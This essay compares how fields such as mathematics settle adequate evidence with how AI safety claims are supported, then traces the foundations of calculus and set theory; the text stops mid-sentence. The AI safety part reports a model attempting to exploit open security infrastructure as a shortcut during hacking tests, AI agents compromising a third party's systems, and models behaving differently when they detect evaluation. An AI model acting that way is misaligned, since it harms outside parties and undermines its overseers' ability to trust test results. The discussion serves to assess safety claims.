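# How fields settle what counts as adequate evidence, applied to AI safety claims

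## What a standard of evidence is, and what AI safety claims assert

A standard of evidence is a field's shared rule for what support a claim needs before people in the field accept it. Mathematicians accept a theorem when someone has proved it. Drug regulators accept that a medicine works when trials in patients show a benefit that chance alone would rarely produce. Nuclear regulators accept a plant as safe enough based on a written argument supported by analyses and test results. The rules differ because the fields have different aims. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "rigor" for roughly this fit between a field's methods and its aims. The standard cases are axiomatic proof in mathematics and stringent experiment in the natural sciences.

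AI safety has no settled rule of this kind. The companies that build the most capable models (often called frontier models) publish statements that a model falls below some danger threshold, or that its protections are adequate, and release models partly on the basis of those statements. Governments have to decide how far to rely on them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the policymakers' position an "evidence dilemma" because acting before strong scientific evidence exists may lead to useless rules, while waiting may allow serious harm.

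### Four questions to ask of any field

Four questions are enough to describe a standard of evidence and to compare one field's with another's:

1. What do people in the field claim?
2. What support does the field require?
3. Who checks that support?
4. What happens when an accepted claim fails?

For mathematics the answers look unusually clear, at least in principle. The claim is a theorem, which often covers infinitely many cases. The required support is a proof, a chain of reasoning that starts from axioms, the statements mathematicians accept without proof. Referees, readers and sometimes software check it. When someone finds an error, the author withdraws the claim. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives the example of Edward Nelson, who announced in 2011 that the Peano axioms, the usual starting point for whole-number arithmetic, contradict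 one another. Almost no mathematicians believed him, but nobody had to argue from authority, because critics could point to a subtle flaw in his argument, and Nelson readily accepted the correction. Klowden and Tao attribute this to the near-universal acceptance of the same foundations, which lets anyone insist that an author spell out an argument until each step can be checked.

Errors are harder to correct when they surface late. In 1970 Noel Baker published a theorem that a transcendental entire function (roughly, a function on the complex numbers that is smooth everywhere and is not a polynomial) has at most one completely invariant domain, meaning a region that the function carries exactly onto itself both forwards and backwards. About fifty years later Rempe-Gillen noticed that a key step in the proof fails, even for a function as simple as *e^z* + *z*. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*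 (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2022) describes the damage. Rempe-Gillen's methods rescued some of the later papers that had relied on the theorem. The main results of others, some of them 35 years old, became open questions again, as did Baker's own. Worst of all, several much-cited works had built on the faulty method itself.

### Ordinary proof and formal proof

Mathematicians can accept a proof with a gap in it for fifty years because the formal definition of proof differs from the one they use in practice. Bayer and colleagues give both definitions. Formally, a proof is a sequence of arguments that starts from given axioms and follows fixed rules of deduction. In practice, it is a sequence of arguments "that convinces an educated reader."

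Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. An ordinary proof, the kind that people write for other people, needs two lines:

> Let the numbers be 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers.
> Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which is even.

A formal proof of the same claim leaves nothing to the reader. Every line cites the rule that permits it:

1. *m* = 2 × *a* (assumption: this is what "*m* is even" means)
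2. *n* = 2 × *b* (assumption: the same for *n*)
3. *m* + *n* = 2 × *a* + 2 × *b* (substitution, from lines 1 and 2)
4. 2 × *a* + 2 × *b* = 2 × (*a* + *b*) (distributive law)
5. *m* + *n* = 2 × (*a* + *b*) (equality is transitive, from lines 3 and 4)
6. There is a whole number *c* with *m* + *n* = 2 × *c* (from line 5, taking *c* = *a* + *b*), which is what "*m* + *n* is even" means

Even this proof leaves out some steps. If we start from the Peano axioms, the distributive law in line 4 is itself a theorem, and a complete formal proof would include its proof too. Nobody needs that much detail for even numbers, but it lets a computer check the proof by matching each line to a rule, without understanding what the lines mean. Software that does this, such as Lean, is called a proof assistant.

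Working mathematicians rarely go back to the axioms. As Granville points out in *Proofs*, they reduce a new result to results that their colleagues have already accepted. Baker's mistake also spread this way. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, estimates that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain significant errors. Formal proof would catch such errors, but it has been slow. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao estimated that translating a written proof into a proof assistant's language takes five to ten times as long as writing it. The time required is falling fast, though. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the company's new models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

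A formal proof leaves people to check only whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a^n* + *b^n* = *c^n* when *n* is greater than 2. Klowden and Tao observe that the usual wording assumes, without saying so, that the natural numbers start at 1. If someone formalizing the theorem lets them start at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and a proof assistant will certify a valid proof that the theorem is false, because the formal statement is not the intended one.

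A specification states precisely what an engineered system must or must not do, much as a theorem's statement sets out what a proof must establish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats specification and verification as separate areas of research. Specification defines the system's purpose, and verification assesses whether the system works as specified. If the specification is bad, even a perfect verification gives little evidence that the system does what it should.

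### What a sample can show

Most fields cannot prove their claims and rely on samples. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts to an AI model and the model never misbehaves. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the prompts are independent random draws from real use, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.003, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 3 prompts in 1,000. For a service that handles a million prompts a day, that bound still allows almost 3,000 failures daily. More testing tightens the bound but never brings it to zero, whereas the proof about even numbers covers every pair.

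The assumption about random draws matters because people who want to misuse a model search for prompts that succeed instead of picking them at random. Nguyen points out that benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, cannot cover every input, so their value depends on how well they represent the conditions of use. Formal verification would remove the dependence on samples, but Nguyen adds that existing methods either scale poorly to modern AI systems or apply only where someone can state precisely what counts as correct.

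### Descriptive results and normative claims

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately safeguarded. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition suited to reviewing papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It covers a published assertion about the safety, controllability or societal risk of a highly capable general-purpose model if the assertion is likely to inform governance, standards or procurement, even if that was not the intent.

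What makes these claims distinctive, in their account, is that they are normative. "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" on HarmBench, a public set of such prompts, is a descriptive result: it reports what happened in a test. "The model is safe enough to release" is normative, because it passes judgement on whether the result suffices. Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a rule for telling them apart. A paper makes a normative claim if its abstract, conclusion or policy implications argue for a deployment decision, for the crossing of a threshold or for the adequacy of a protection. (Their own tables are a bit looser than the rule and class a HarmBench pass rate as normative outright. This is understandable, since few developers publish a refusal rate without hoping that readers will draw a conclusion from it.)

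Whether a 94% refusal rate is enough depends on what the other 6% of prompts asked for, how many people will try them, and what other protections are in place. It also depends on how much risk people ought to accept, which no test measures. Even a proof that the model refuses every prompt on the list would be a descriptive result, though a very strong one.

Normative claims also tend to have the least checkable support. Vishwarupe and colleagues compare typical disclosures for three kinds of results. Ordinary machine-learning results often come with code, model weights and a fixed test set. Safety evaluations come with a summary statistic, and reports on whether a model could help someone build a weapon come as prose with no protocol. They call this pattern an "evidential inversion" and propose disclosure rules for conference papers to correct it.

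### Claims about capability, behaviour and safeguards

Safety claims assert different things, and the same evidence can't support all of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a 1 September announcement about a model then awaiting release, contains a claim of each main kind.

One kind of AI safety claim is about capability, or what a model can do. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own risk rules, which roughly means that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, the model broke out of a hardened browser and took control of an operating system through previously unknown flaws. A few demonstrations like these are strong evidence that a model *can* do something.

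Claims that a model *cannot* do something are much harder to support. Anthropic concluded that another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the highly specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs for a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, says that most of that conclusion rests on the model's failures to give good strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance when testers asked for them. These failures are evidence, but they occurred with particular testers using particular methods, and one success by someone more skilful would overturn the conclusion.

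A claim about behaviour concerns what the model tends to do when it could do otherwise. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra respects safety restrictions far more reliably than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, the company gave both models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security infrastructure open to attack as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the shortcut in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that these figures describe behaviour under test conditions, without the usual cyber safeguards, and not in normal use. Another reason for care, with no parallel in testing drugs or bridges, is that models now distinguish evaluations from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues.

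The release decision depends on the claim about safeguards, the protections around a model. OpenAI stated that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. One supporting result is descriptive. In the company's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That result alone doesn't show that the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI reaches that conclusion by adding other layers, such as automated monitoring and restricted access to the strongest capabilities, and by applying the notion of acceptable risk in its own framework.

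The four questions show a clear contrast between Astra and mathematics. We can say what OpenAI claims and what support it offers. But the company wrote the threshold, ran much of the testing and judged the result, with outside testers in a supporting role. On failure, OpenAI refers to an earlier incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of a third party, Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks and strengthening its protections. The company chose that response itself, and another company could have chosen differently, though the response may well have been right.

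### From test results to an argument for safety

The tests in these examples are evaluations, which measure what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers or outsiders can run them before or after release. The results describe the model, so someone still has to argue from them that the system is safe enough.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The method comes from British nuclear regulation in the 1960s. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI researchers for borrowing the name but much less of the practice. In safety engineering, work on the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired, while AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model.

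Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment, the tendency of a model to act against human intentions, consists of eight numbered claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training these models received, and direct assessment of them. Two of the four support only "somewhat unlikely". Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail from the same cause, so a critic would want to examine whether these four could. A formal proof has no steps of this sort, because each line either follows from the earlier ones or does not.

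This leaves two questions about AI safety claims. The first is how researchers, companies and governments could agree on what evidence is good enough when the people with the best access to it also have a product to sell. Other fields, including mathematics, have faced versions of this problem, and their standards took decades to settle. The second is whether proof could supply the evidence. Provably safe AI is AI that has been formally proved to meet a safety specification. A sceptic could check the proof with software instead of trusting the developer's judgement. However, the specification would have to capture enough of what people mean by "safe", and researchers would have to deal with the discovery in the 1930s that, for some questions about programs, no single algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

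## Infinitesimals and the rebuilding of calculus, 1734–1872

Calculus is the mathematics of rates of change and of areas. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz invented it independently in the late seventeenth century, and for about 150 years mathematicians relied on it without a satisfactory justification for its central step. They trusted it because its answers kept turning out right. By 1872 they no longer accepted that reason and had replaced the basic definitions of calculus, including the definition of a number.

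### The step Berkeley attacked

The derivative of *x*² is the rate at which *x*² grows as *x* grows. To find it, Leibniz's followers used infinitesimals, quantities smaller than every ordinary positive number but not zero. Newton preferred to describe increments that shrink until they vanish, though the algebra comes out the same. Write *o* for such an increment:

1. Increase *x* by *o*. Then *x*² becomes (*x* + *o*)² = *x*² + 2*xo* + *o*².
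2. Subtract the old value, *x*². The increase is 2*xo* + *o*².
3. Divide by *o*, which makes sense only if *o* is not zero. The ratio is 2*x* + *o*.
4. Drop *o*, as if it were zero. The derivative is 2*x*. (This is the step Berkeley attacked.)

The answer is right, but step 3 requires *o* to be nonzero and step 4 sets it to zero. In *The Analyst* (1734), the philosopher George Berkeley objected that if an argument starts from a supposition and later rejects it, everything that came from the supposition must be rejected too. He thought this rule too plain to need proof. Under it, setting *o* to zero in step 4 means giving up the ratio in step 3. Setting *o* to zero from the start doesn't help, because then step 2 gives an increase of zero and there is nothing to divide. Berkeley called the vanishing increments "Ghosts of departed Quantities".

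His motive was religious. He addressed the book to an "infidel mathematician" and wanted to show that people who mocked the mysteries of faith accepted mysteries of their own. He accepted the theorems, and tried to explain how bad reasoning could produce them by arguing that two errors cancel. Suppose the area under a curve, up to the point *x*, is *x*², and we want the curve's height *y*. Extending the area to *x* + *o* adds 2*xo* + *o*². The added strip consists of a rectangle of area *yo* and a small corner piece. If the corner's area is exactly *o*², it cancels the other *o*², and *y* = 2*x* follows without treating *o* as zero. But the argument is circular, since the corner has that area only if the height is already 2*x*.

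Some recent historians think Berkeley misread Leibniz. According to *Is mathematical history written by the victors?* (2013), Leibniz never treated the increment as zero. He discarded it under his own "transcendental law of homogeneity", which lets the mathematician drop a term that is infinitely small beside the others. *Leibniz's Laws of Continuity and Homogeneity* (2012) concludes that Leibniz's system contained no contradiction. This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it is a weaker answer to Berkeley's wider complaint. Berkeley knew that Leibniz's followers discarded infinitesimals by rule, and he wanted to know what justified doing so.

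### Why mathematicians kept the method

Eighteenth-century mathematicians kept calculus because it solved problems. The historian Judith Grabiner recounts in *Who Gave You the Epsilon?* (1983) that they used it to solve the equations for vibrating strings and the motions of the solar system, and rewrote all of mechanics in its language. Her example of their style is Leonhard Euler's sum of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, the reciprocals of the squares.

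Euler began with the series for the sine, sin *x* = *x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120 − …. The sine is zero at 0, ±π, ±2π and so on. Dividing by *x* and writing *u* for *x*² gave him

> 1 − *u*/6 + *u*²/120 − … = 0, with roots *u* = π², 4π², 9π², …

For a polynomial whose constant term is 1, the reciprocals of the roots add up to the coefficient of *u* with its sign changed. Euler applied this rule to his infinite series as though it were a polynomial:

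> 1/π² + 1/(4π²) + 1/(9π²) + … = 1/6, so 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6

He had proved nothing that justified this, but anybody could check the result by adding up terms. The first thousand come to 1.6439, and π²/6 is 1.6449.

Berkeley objected that mathematicians who justify their principles by their conclusions must "take up with Induction, and bid adieu to Demonstration". He was right that they had changed their standard of evidence without admitting it, but the induction was a good one. Grabiner finds that they were usually right, partly because men like Euler had deep insight and partly because they worked mostly with power series (sums of multiples of *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on), functions of one real variable and functions that arose from physics, where mistakes are rare. Their success was therefore good evidence for the method on problems of that kind, but much weaker evidence for it on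 others. Anthropic's risk report counts experience with earlier models as evidence about a new one, which raises a similar question, because the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the models resemble each other.

### Cauchy's definitions and the modern limit

In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published his lectures at the École Polytechnique in Paris as the *Cours d'analyse*. He promised "all the rigor one demands from geometry", which Katz (2021), in *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours*, takes to mean Euclid's standard. Cauchy refused to assume that rules for finite expressions also hold for infinite ones. For example, he re-proved Euler's sum by calculating the gap between π²/6 and the sum of the first *n* terms, then showing that this gap becomes arbitrarily small as *n* grows.

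His main definitions, slightly shortened, were these:

- **Limit:** if the successive values of a variable approach a fixed value and end up differing from it by as little as we wish, that fixed value is their limit.
- **Infinitesimal:** a variable becomes infinitesimal when its successive values fall below any given number.
- **Continuity:** a function is continuous between two bounds if, between them, an infinitely small increase in the variable always produces an infinitely small increase in the function.

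Historians disagree about how modern Cauchy's approach is. Grabiner credits him with the first proofs in today's style, because he turned his verbal definitions into inequalities when he needed them. Katz objects that Cauchy uses infinitesimals throughout his work, and that the *Cours* never shows one small quantity depending on another as modern proofs do. Grabiner's best example comes from a later textbook, published in 1823, where Cauchy does choose one small number to suit another. Both readings have some merit, and Cauchy may not have felt that he had to choose between infinitesimals and inequalities.

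The modern definition of a limit uses only ordinary numbers. A function *f* has the limit *L* at *a* if, for every number ε > 0, there is a number δ > 0 such that

> |*f*(*t*) − *L*| < ε whenever 0 < |*t* − *a*| < δ

Here ε is a tolerance that a critic may set as small as they like, and the person making the claim has to find a δ that meets it. The derivative of *x*² is then the limit, as *h* approaches 0, of ((*x* + *h*)² − *x*²)/*h*:

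1. For every *h* other than zero, the ratio equals 2*x* + *h*.
2. Its distance from 2*x* is |*h*|.
3. Given any ε, choose δ = ε. Whenever 0 < |*h*| < δ, the ratio lies within ε of 2*x*. So the limit is 2*x*.

If the critic demands an error below 0.001, any non-zero *h* smaller than 0.001 will do. Nobody sets *h* to zero or discards it, so Berkeley's objection no longer applies. Grabiner argues that no adequate reply to Berkeley was possible until mathematicians saw that an equation about limits is shorthand for a sequence of inequalities, which she calls "a subtle and difficult idea".

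### Cauchy's false theorem

The sum of any finite number of continuous functions is continuous. Cauchy claimed in 1821 that the same holds for an infinite series if every term is continuous near some point and the series converges there.

Niels Henrik Abel, a young Norwegian who greatly admired the *Cours*, pointed out in a footnote of 1826 that the theorem "suffers exceptions". His example was

> sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − ¼ sin 4φ + …

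Each term is a smooth wave, and the series converges for every φ. Ortega Ríos, in *Niels Abel estudia el curso de Análisis del Profesor Cauchy*, calculates that the sum is φ/2 between −π and π. As φ rises towards π, the sum rises towards π/2, about 1.57. At π itself every term is zero, so the sum is zero. Just beyond π the sum is close to −1.57, so this sum of continuous functions has a jump at π.

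Cauchy's proof split the sum *s* into the first *n* terms, *sₙ*, and a remainder, *rₙ*. The first part is continuous because it is a finite sum, and the remainder becomes negligible once *n* is large. The problem, as Ortega Ríos explains, is that the *n* required may depend on the point. In Abel's series, at a distance of 0.1 from π, it takes about 100 terms to bring the remainder below 0.1 and keep it there. At a distance of 0.01 it takes about 1,000 terms, and at 0.001 about 10,000. The number keeps growing as the point approaches π, so no single *n* works for every point near π.

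The repair was to distinguish two kinds of convergence:

- A series converges **pointwise** if, for each *x* and each ε > 0, there is an *N* such that |*rₙ*(*x*)| < ε for all *n* ≥ *N*. Here *N* may depend on *x*.
- It converges **uniformly** if, for each ε > 0, there is one *N* that works for every *x* at once.

With uniform convergence the theorem is true, and the proof is short. For any ε > 0, some *N* keeps the remainder below ε/3 everywhere. Since *s_N* is continuous, a small enough step in *x* changes it by less than ε/3. The remainders at the two ends of the step contribute less than ε/3 each, so *s* changes by less than ε/3 + ε/3 + ε/3 = ε.

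Mathematicians took much longer to find this condition than to find the exception. Abel's own paper contains a theorem on series whose proof tacitly assumes uniformity, as Houzel (2021) shows in a survey of his work. Abel seems to have been uneasy about the proof, because he returned to the theorem in an unpublished memoir, but his new proof has a gap too. Seidel and Stokes published further exceptions in the 1840s, according to *A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011). Cauchy did not restate his theorem until 1853, when he required the sum of the terms from *n* onwards to become infinitely small "always". He tested this condition on a close relative of Abel's series that jumps at 0 instead of π. At *x* = 1/*n*, the remainder stays near 0.62 however large *n* is, so the series fails the condition. Baker's faulty theorem,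 described earlier, lasted fifty years because nobody noticed the gap, whereas a counterexample to Cauchy's theorem was in print after five years and mathematicians still needed decades to say exactly what was missing.

### Weierstrass's function and Dedekind's numbers

Most mathematicians of the early nineteenth century expected a continuous curve to have a definite slope except at isolated points. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass, who taught in Berlin, presented a continuous function that has no derivative anywhere. It is a sum of waves of the form *aⁿ* cos(*bⁿ*π*x*). With *a* = ½ and *b* = 13, it begins

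> cos π*x* + ½ cos 13π*x* + ¼ cos 169π*x* + …

The heights of the waves shrink like 1, ½, ¼, …, at the same rate for every *x*, so the series converges uniformly and its sum is continuous by the repaired theorem. But each wave is half as high as the one before and oscillates thirteen times as fast, so its steepest slope is 6.5 times as steep. These slopes could in principle cancel out, but Weierstrass proved that they do not, and that the sum has no slope at any point, if *b* is an odd whole number, *a* lies between 0 and 1, and *ab* is greater than 1 + 3π/2, about 5.7. A sketch of a typical curve would have suggested that a continuous function has a slope at most points, so after 1872 a picture could no longer support a claim about all continuous functions.

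The remaining gap concerned the real numbers. Cauchy had proved that a continuous function that is negative at one point and positive at another must be zero somewhere in between. Yet *x*² − 2 is negative at 1 and positive at 2, and no fraction makes it zero, so the proof must use some property that the real numbers have and the fractions lack. That property is completeness. In one form, it means that every increasing sequence that stays below some bound has a limit. Grabiner notes that Cauchy assumed this without saying so.

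Richard Dedekind, in *Continuity and Irrational Numbers* (1872), built numbers for which he could prove that every bounded increasing sequence has a limit. He divided all the fractions, positive and negative, into a lower set and an upper set, with every member of the lower set smaller than every member of the upper. In the usual modern version, the lower set also has no largest member. Each such division, or cut, is a real number. The square root of 2, for example, is the cut whose lower set contains zero, the negative fractions and the positive fractions whose square is less than 2. One number is smaller than another if its lower set lies strictly inside the other's. If an increasing sequence of cuts stays below some bound, merging all their lower sets gives the lower set of a new cut, which is the limit. Calculus no longer depended on intuitions about motion or geometry, but it now depended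 on infinite sets, for which nobody had yet written down rules.

### What drove the change

Berkeley found the flaw and made it known, but that seems to be about the extent of his influence. Cauchy's successors removed the flaw, and the *Cours* itself appeared 87 years after *The Analyst*. Grabiner's evidence about the people involved is stronger than this gap in dates. Maclaurin, d'Alembert, Lagrange, Carnot and possibly Euler all knew of Berkeley's attack and wrote something about foundations, but of the leading mathematicians, only Maclaurin spent much time on the question because of it.

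She gives more weight to changes inside the profession. By the 1770s Lagrange feared that the old methods were running out of results. In 1784 he and his colleagues made the foundations of calculus the subject of the Berlin Academy's prize. No entry satisfied him, but two grew into books. Mathematicians were also moving from royal courts to teaching posts, where they had to explain basic concepts to students. Cauchy and Weierstrass both developed their foundations through their lectures, and Dedekind first thought about continuity while teaching in Zurich. But teaching can't be the whole explanation. Ortega Ríos reports that Cauchy's engineering students found his courses very hard, and that some of his colleagues saw no need for so much rigour.

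Mathematicians also needed the right tools. Euler, d'Alembert and Lagrange had become expert at bounding the error in an approximation after *n* terms. Cauchy used the same inequalities to find how many terms keep the error below a given size. The use of ε probably comes from this work, where it stood for *erreur*, French for "error".

Counterexamples came too late to explain the *Cours*, but they explain much of what followed. Abel's exception was a trigonometric series of the kind that Joseph Fourier had made central to the study of heat. According to *Cauchy sum theorem*, an entry in the online mathematics reference nLab, Fourier already knew of such series. These series lay outside the problems on which the old methods had earned their reputation, and eighteenth-century habits led good mathematicians into error when they worked with them.

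### Robinson's infinitesimals

The new definitions made infinitesimals unnecessary but did not show that they were wrong. *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1908 the German mathematician Felix Klein still thought a sound theory of them possible, though he judged that nobody had "achieved anything positive". Abraham Robinson produced such a theory in 1961. His nonstandard analysis extends the real numbers to a larger system, the hyperreals, which includes infinitesimals and infinitely large numbers. The two systems obey the same laws, in the sense that any statement in a certain formal language is true of one exactly when its counterpart is true of the other. Every hyperreal that is not infinitely large is infinitely close to exactly one real number, called its standard part.

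The old calculation now goes through almost unchanged. For a nonzero infinitesimal *o*, the ratio is 2*x* + *o*. The derivative is defined as the standard part of that ratio, which is 2*x*. This doesn't require 2*x* + *o* to equal 2*x*, so *o* never has to be both nonzero and zero. Cauchy's "always" also makes sense in this system. If the remainder has to be infinitesimal at every point, including new points such as 1/*n* for an infinite *n*, the condition is equivalent to uniform convergence, and his theorem of 1853 is correct. Katz presents a later theory that adds infinitesimals to the usual axioms for sets without changing which statements about ordinary sets mathematicians can prove.

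Robinson called Berkeley's criticism "a brilliant exposure of their logical inconsistencies". His defence of infinitesimals relied on twentieth-century logic, so no one could have offered it in 1734, when the method's users could cite little in its support except its record of correct answers.

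## Infinite sets, paradoxes and the choice of axioms, 1874–1963

Dedekind had defined every real number as an infinite set of fractions. Georg Cantor, who taught in Halle and corresponded with him, studied infinite sets for their own sake, though many colleagues doubted that such sets existed. Around 1900 the most natural rule for forming sets turned out to be contradictory. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, dates the resulting crisis to roughly 1900–1930. By its end, mathematicians shared a list of axioms but still disagreed about what infinite sets are, or whether they exist.

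### Cantor's diagonal argument

Two sets have the same size, in Cantor's sense, if someone can pair off their members with none left over. By this test there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since *n* pairs with 2*n*. In 1874 Cantor proved that no such pairing exists between the whole numbers and the real numbers. Seventeen years later Cantor, in *On an elementary question in set theory*, gave a much simpler proof, about infinite sequences of two symbols, *m* and *w*:

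1. Suppose someone offers a list *E*₁, *E*₂, *E*₃, … that is meant to contain every such sequence.
2. Build a new sequence *E*₀ whose *n*th symbol is whichever symbol *Eₙ* does not have in its *n*th place.
3. For every *n*, *E*₀ differs from *Eₙ* in the *n*th place, so *E*₀ is not on the list.
4. The list could have been any list, so no list contains every sequence.

The new sequence comes from changing each symbol on the diagonal:

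| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E*₁ | **m** | m | m | m | … |
| *E*₂ | w | **w** | w | w | … |
| *E*₃ | m | w | **m** | w | … |
| *E*₄ | w | m | m | **w** | … |
| *E*₀ | w | m | w | m | … |

Adding *E*₀ to the list doesn't help, because the same steps then produce another missing sequence. If we read *m* as 0 and *w* as 1, the sequences become binary expansions of the numbers from 0 to 1, and the argument also covers the real numbers, after a small correction for numbers with two expansions.

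Cantor saw that the idea works for any set *L*. Suppose someone pairs each member *z* of *L* with a subset *S_z* of *L*. The members *z* that are not in their own *S_z* form a subset of *L*. This subset differs from each *S_z* in whether it contains *z*, so no member is paired with it. Every set therefore has more subsets than members, and there is no largest infinite size.

### Kronecker's objection

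Leopold Kronecker, one of the leading mathematicians in Berlin, rejected such conclusions. He would presumably have accepted Step 2, which is a rule that anybody can follow, but he objected to "every such sequence". *Kronecker's Algorithmic Mathematics* (2008) says he doubted the idea of the most general real number, as opposed to particular numbers such as π, for which he could write down a formula.

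According to *On Arithmetization* (Petri and Schappacher, 2007), Kronecker also held that a definition should come with a method for deciding whether it applies to a given object, and he rejected indirect proofs of existence. For example, a polynomial is irreducible if it has no factors of lower degree. Kronecker thought this notion lacked a firm foundation without a method that either factors a given polynomial or proves that it cannot be factored, and he outlined such a method.

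*Kronecker's Algorithmic Mathematics* gives an example of the reasoning Kronecker opposed. An unknown rule produces an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and a number is defined as 1 if the sequence contains infinitely many ones and 0 otherwise. A follower of Cantor accepts this as a valid definition, but we can't determine which number it is, however many terms we examine.

In *Kronecker's Place in History*, Edwards found little evidence of Kronecker's alleged hostility to Cantor, which popular histories blame for driving Cantor towards a breakdown. Edwards openly takes Kronecker's side, so his account calls for some caution, but he also concedes that Kronecker never seriously began writing out his alternative foundation for mathematics. Mathematicians could see how Cantor's sets were useful to them and had no finished alternative to compare them with.

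### Russell's paradox

Gottlob Frege, a logician in Jena, hoped to derive arithmetic from logic alone. His system allowed any condition to determine a set, so that "is even" determines the set of even numbers. In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that this was inconsistent:

1. Let *R* be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.
2. If *R* is a member of *R*, it fails the condition for membership, so it is not a member of *R*.
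3. If *R* is not a member of *R*, it meets the condition, so it is a member of *R*.

Russell found his paradox by studying Cantor's theorem. If there were a set of all sets, we could pair each set with itself, and *R*, the collection of all sets that are not members of themselves, would be Cantor's diagonal collection. Ernst Zermelo, who worked with Hilbert at Göttingen, found the paradox independently.

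In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. Frege's system could therefore prove even that 1 = 2, so a proof within it was no longer evidence of anything. The second volume of his book was nearly printed when he added an appendix that began, "Hardly anything more unwelcome can befall a scientific writer". In it he admitted that he had never found the law that led to the contradiction as obvious as his others, but that he had known of no substitute and still could not see how arithmetic could do without it.

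Calculus had survived for 150 years with a step nobody could justify, partly because its users never stated their rules exactly enough for a critic to refute them. Frege had stated his in full, which allowed Russell to show in a single letter that they led to a contradiction.

### Zermelo's proof and the axiom of choice

Cantor's theory of infinite sizes needed every set to have a well-ordering, an arrangement in which every non-empty part has a first member. The usual order is a well-ordering for the whole numbers but not for the real numbers, since there is no smallest real number greater than zero, and nobody had found another arrangement of the real numbers that works. Cantor at first called it a law of thought that every set can be well-ordered, and later tried to prove it.

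Zermelo succeeded in 1904 by using a principle now known as the axiom of choice. It states that, for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks one member from each. For a set *M*, his proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Let γ be a function that picks a member from every non-empty subset of *M*.
2. Put γ(*M*) first. Then apply γ to whatever remains to get the next member, and keep going in this way, beyond infinitely many steps if necessary.
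3. Any two orderings built by this rule agree as far as the shorter one goes, so together they form one longest ordering.
4. If that ordering left anything out, γ would pick a member of the remainder and the ordering could be extended. So it contains all of *M*.

We can often make infinitely many choices without an axiom. For example, we can take the smaller number from each of infinitely many pairs of real numbers. But there is no evident rule for choosing one member from each of infinitely many pairs of *sets* of real numbers. Zermelo's principle is the assumption that such a selection exists even without a rule.

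Three leading French analysts, René Baire, Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue, could not accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice*, they held that a mathematical object exists only if someone can define it uniquely. Borel complained in 1905 that Zermelo's proof gave no law for making the choices and so defined no well-ordering. Jacques Hadamard, who exchanged letters with the three that year, saw that they were arguing about whether an object can exist when nobody can fully describe it. In Italy, Giuseppe Peano objected that the principle did not follow from the basic principles of his own system.

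Zermelo answered in 1908 with a new three-page proof and seventeen pages of replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zermelo's Axiomatization of Set Theory* (2013) sets out his defence. He pointed out that Peano must have compiled his list of principles by looking at what mathematicians actually do, and that the same method would yield the axiom of choice, which they already applied "without hesitation everywhere in mathematical deduction". He listed seven problems that he thought nobody could treat without it. He also compared it to Euclid's axiom of parallels. Geometers had shown that this axiom could not be proved from the others, but no one proposed giving up the theory of parallels for that reason.

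Berkeley had mocked mathematicians for justifying their principles by their conclusions. Zermelo did the same, but he stated his principle openly so that others could reject it. His argument was especially awkward for the French critics, because Lebesgue's own theory of length and area depends on a weak form of choice. The usual proof that the lengths of infinitely many separate sets add up covers each set closely with intervals, which requires choosing a covering for every set at once.

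### The axioms of 1908

Two weeks after that paper, Zermelo submitted a full list of axioms for sets:

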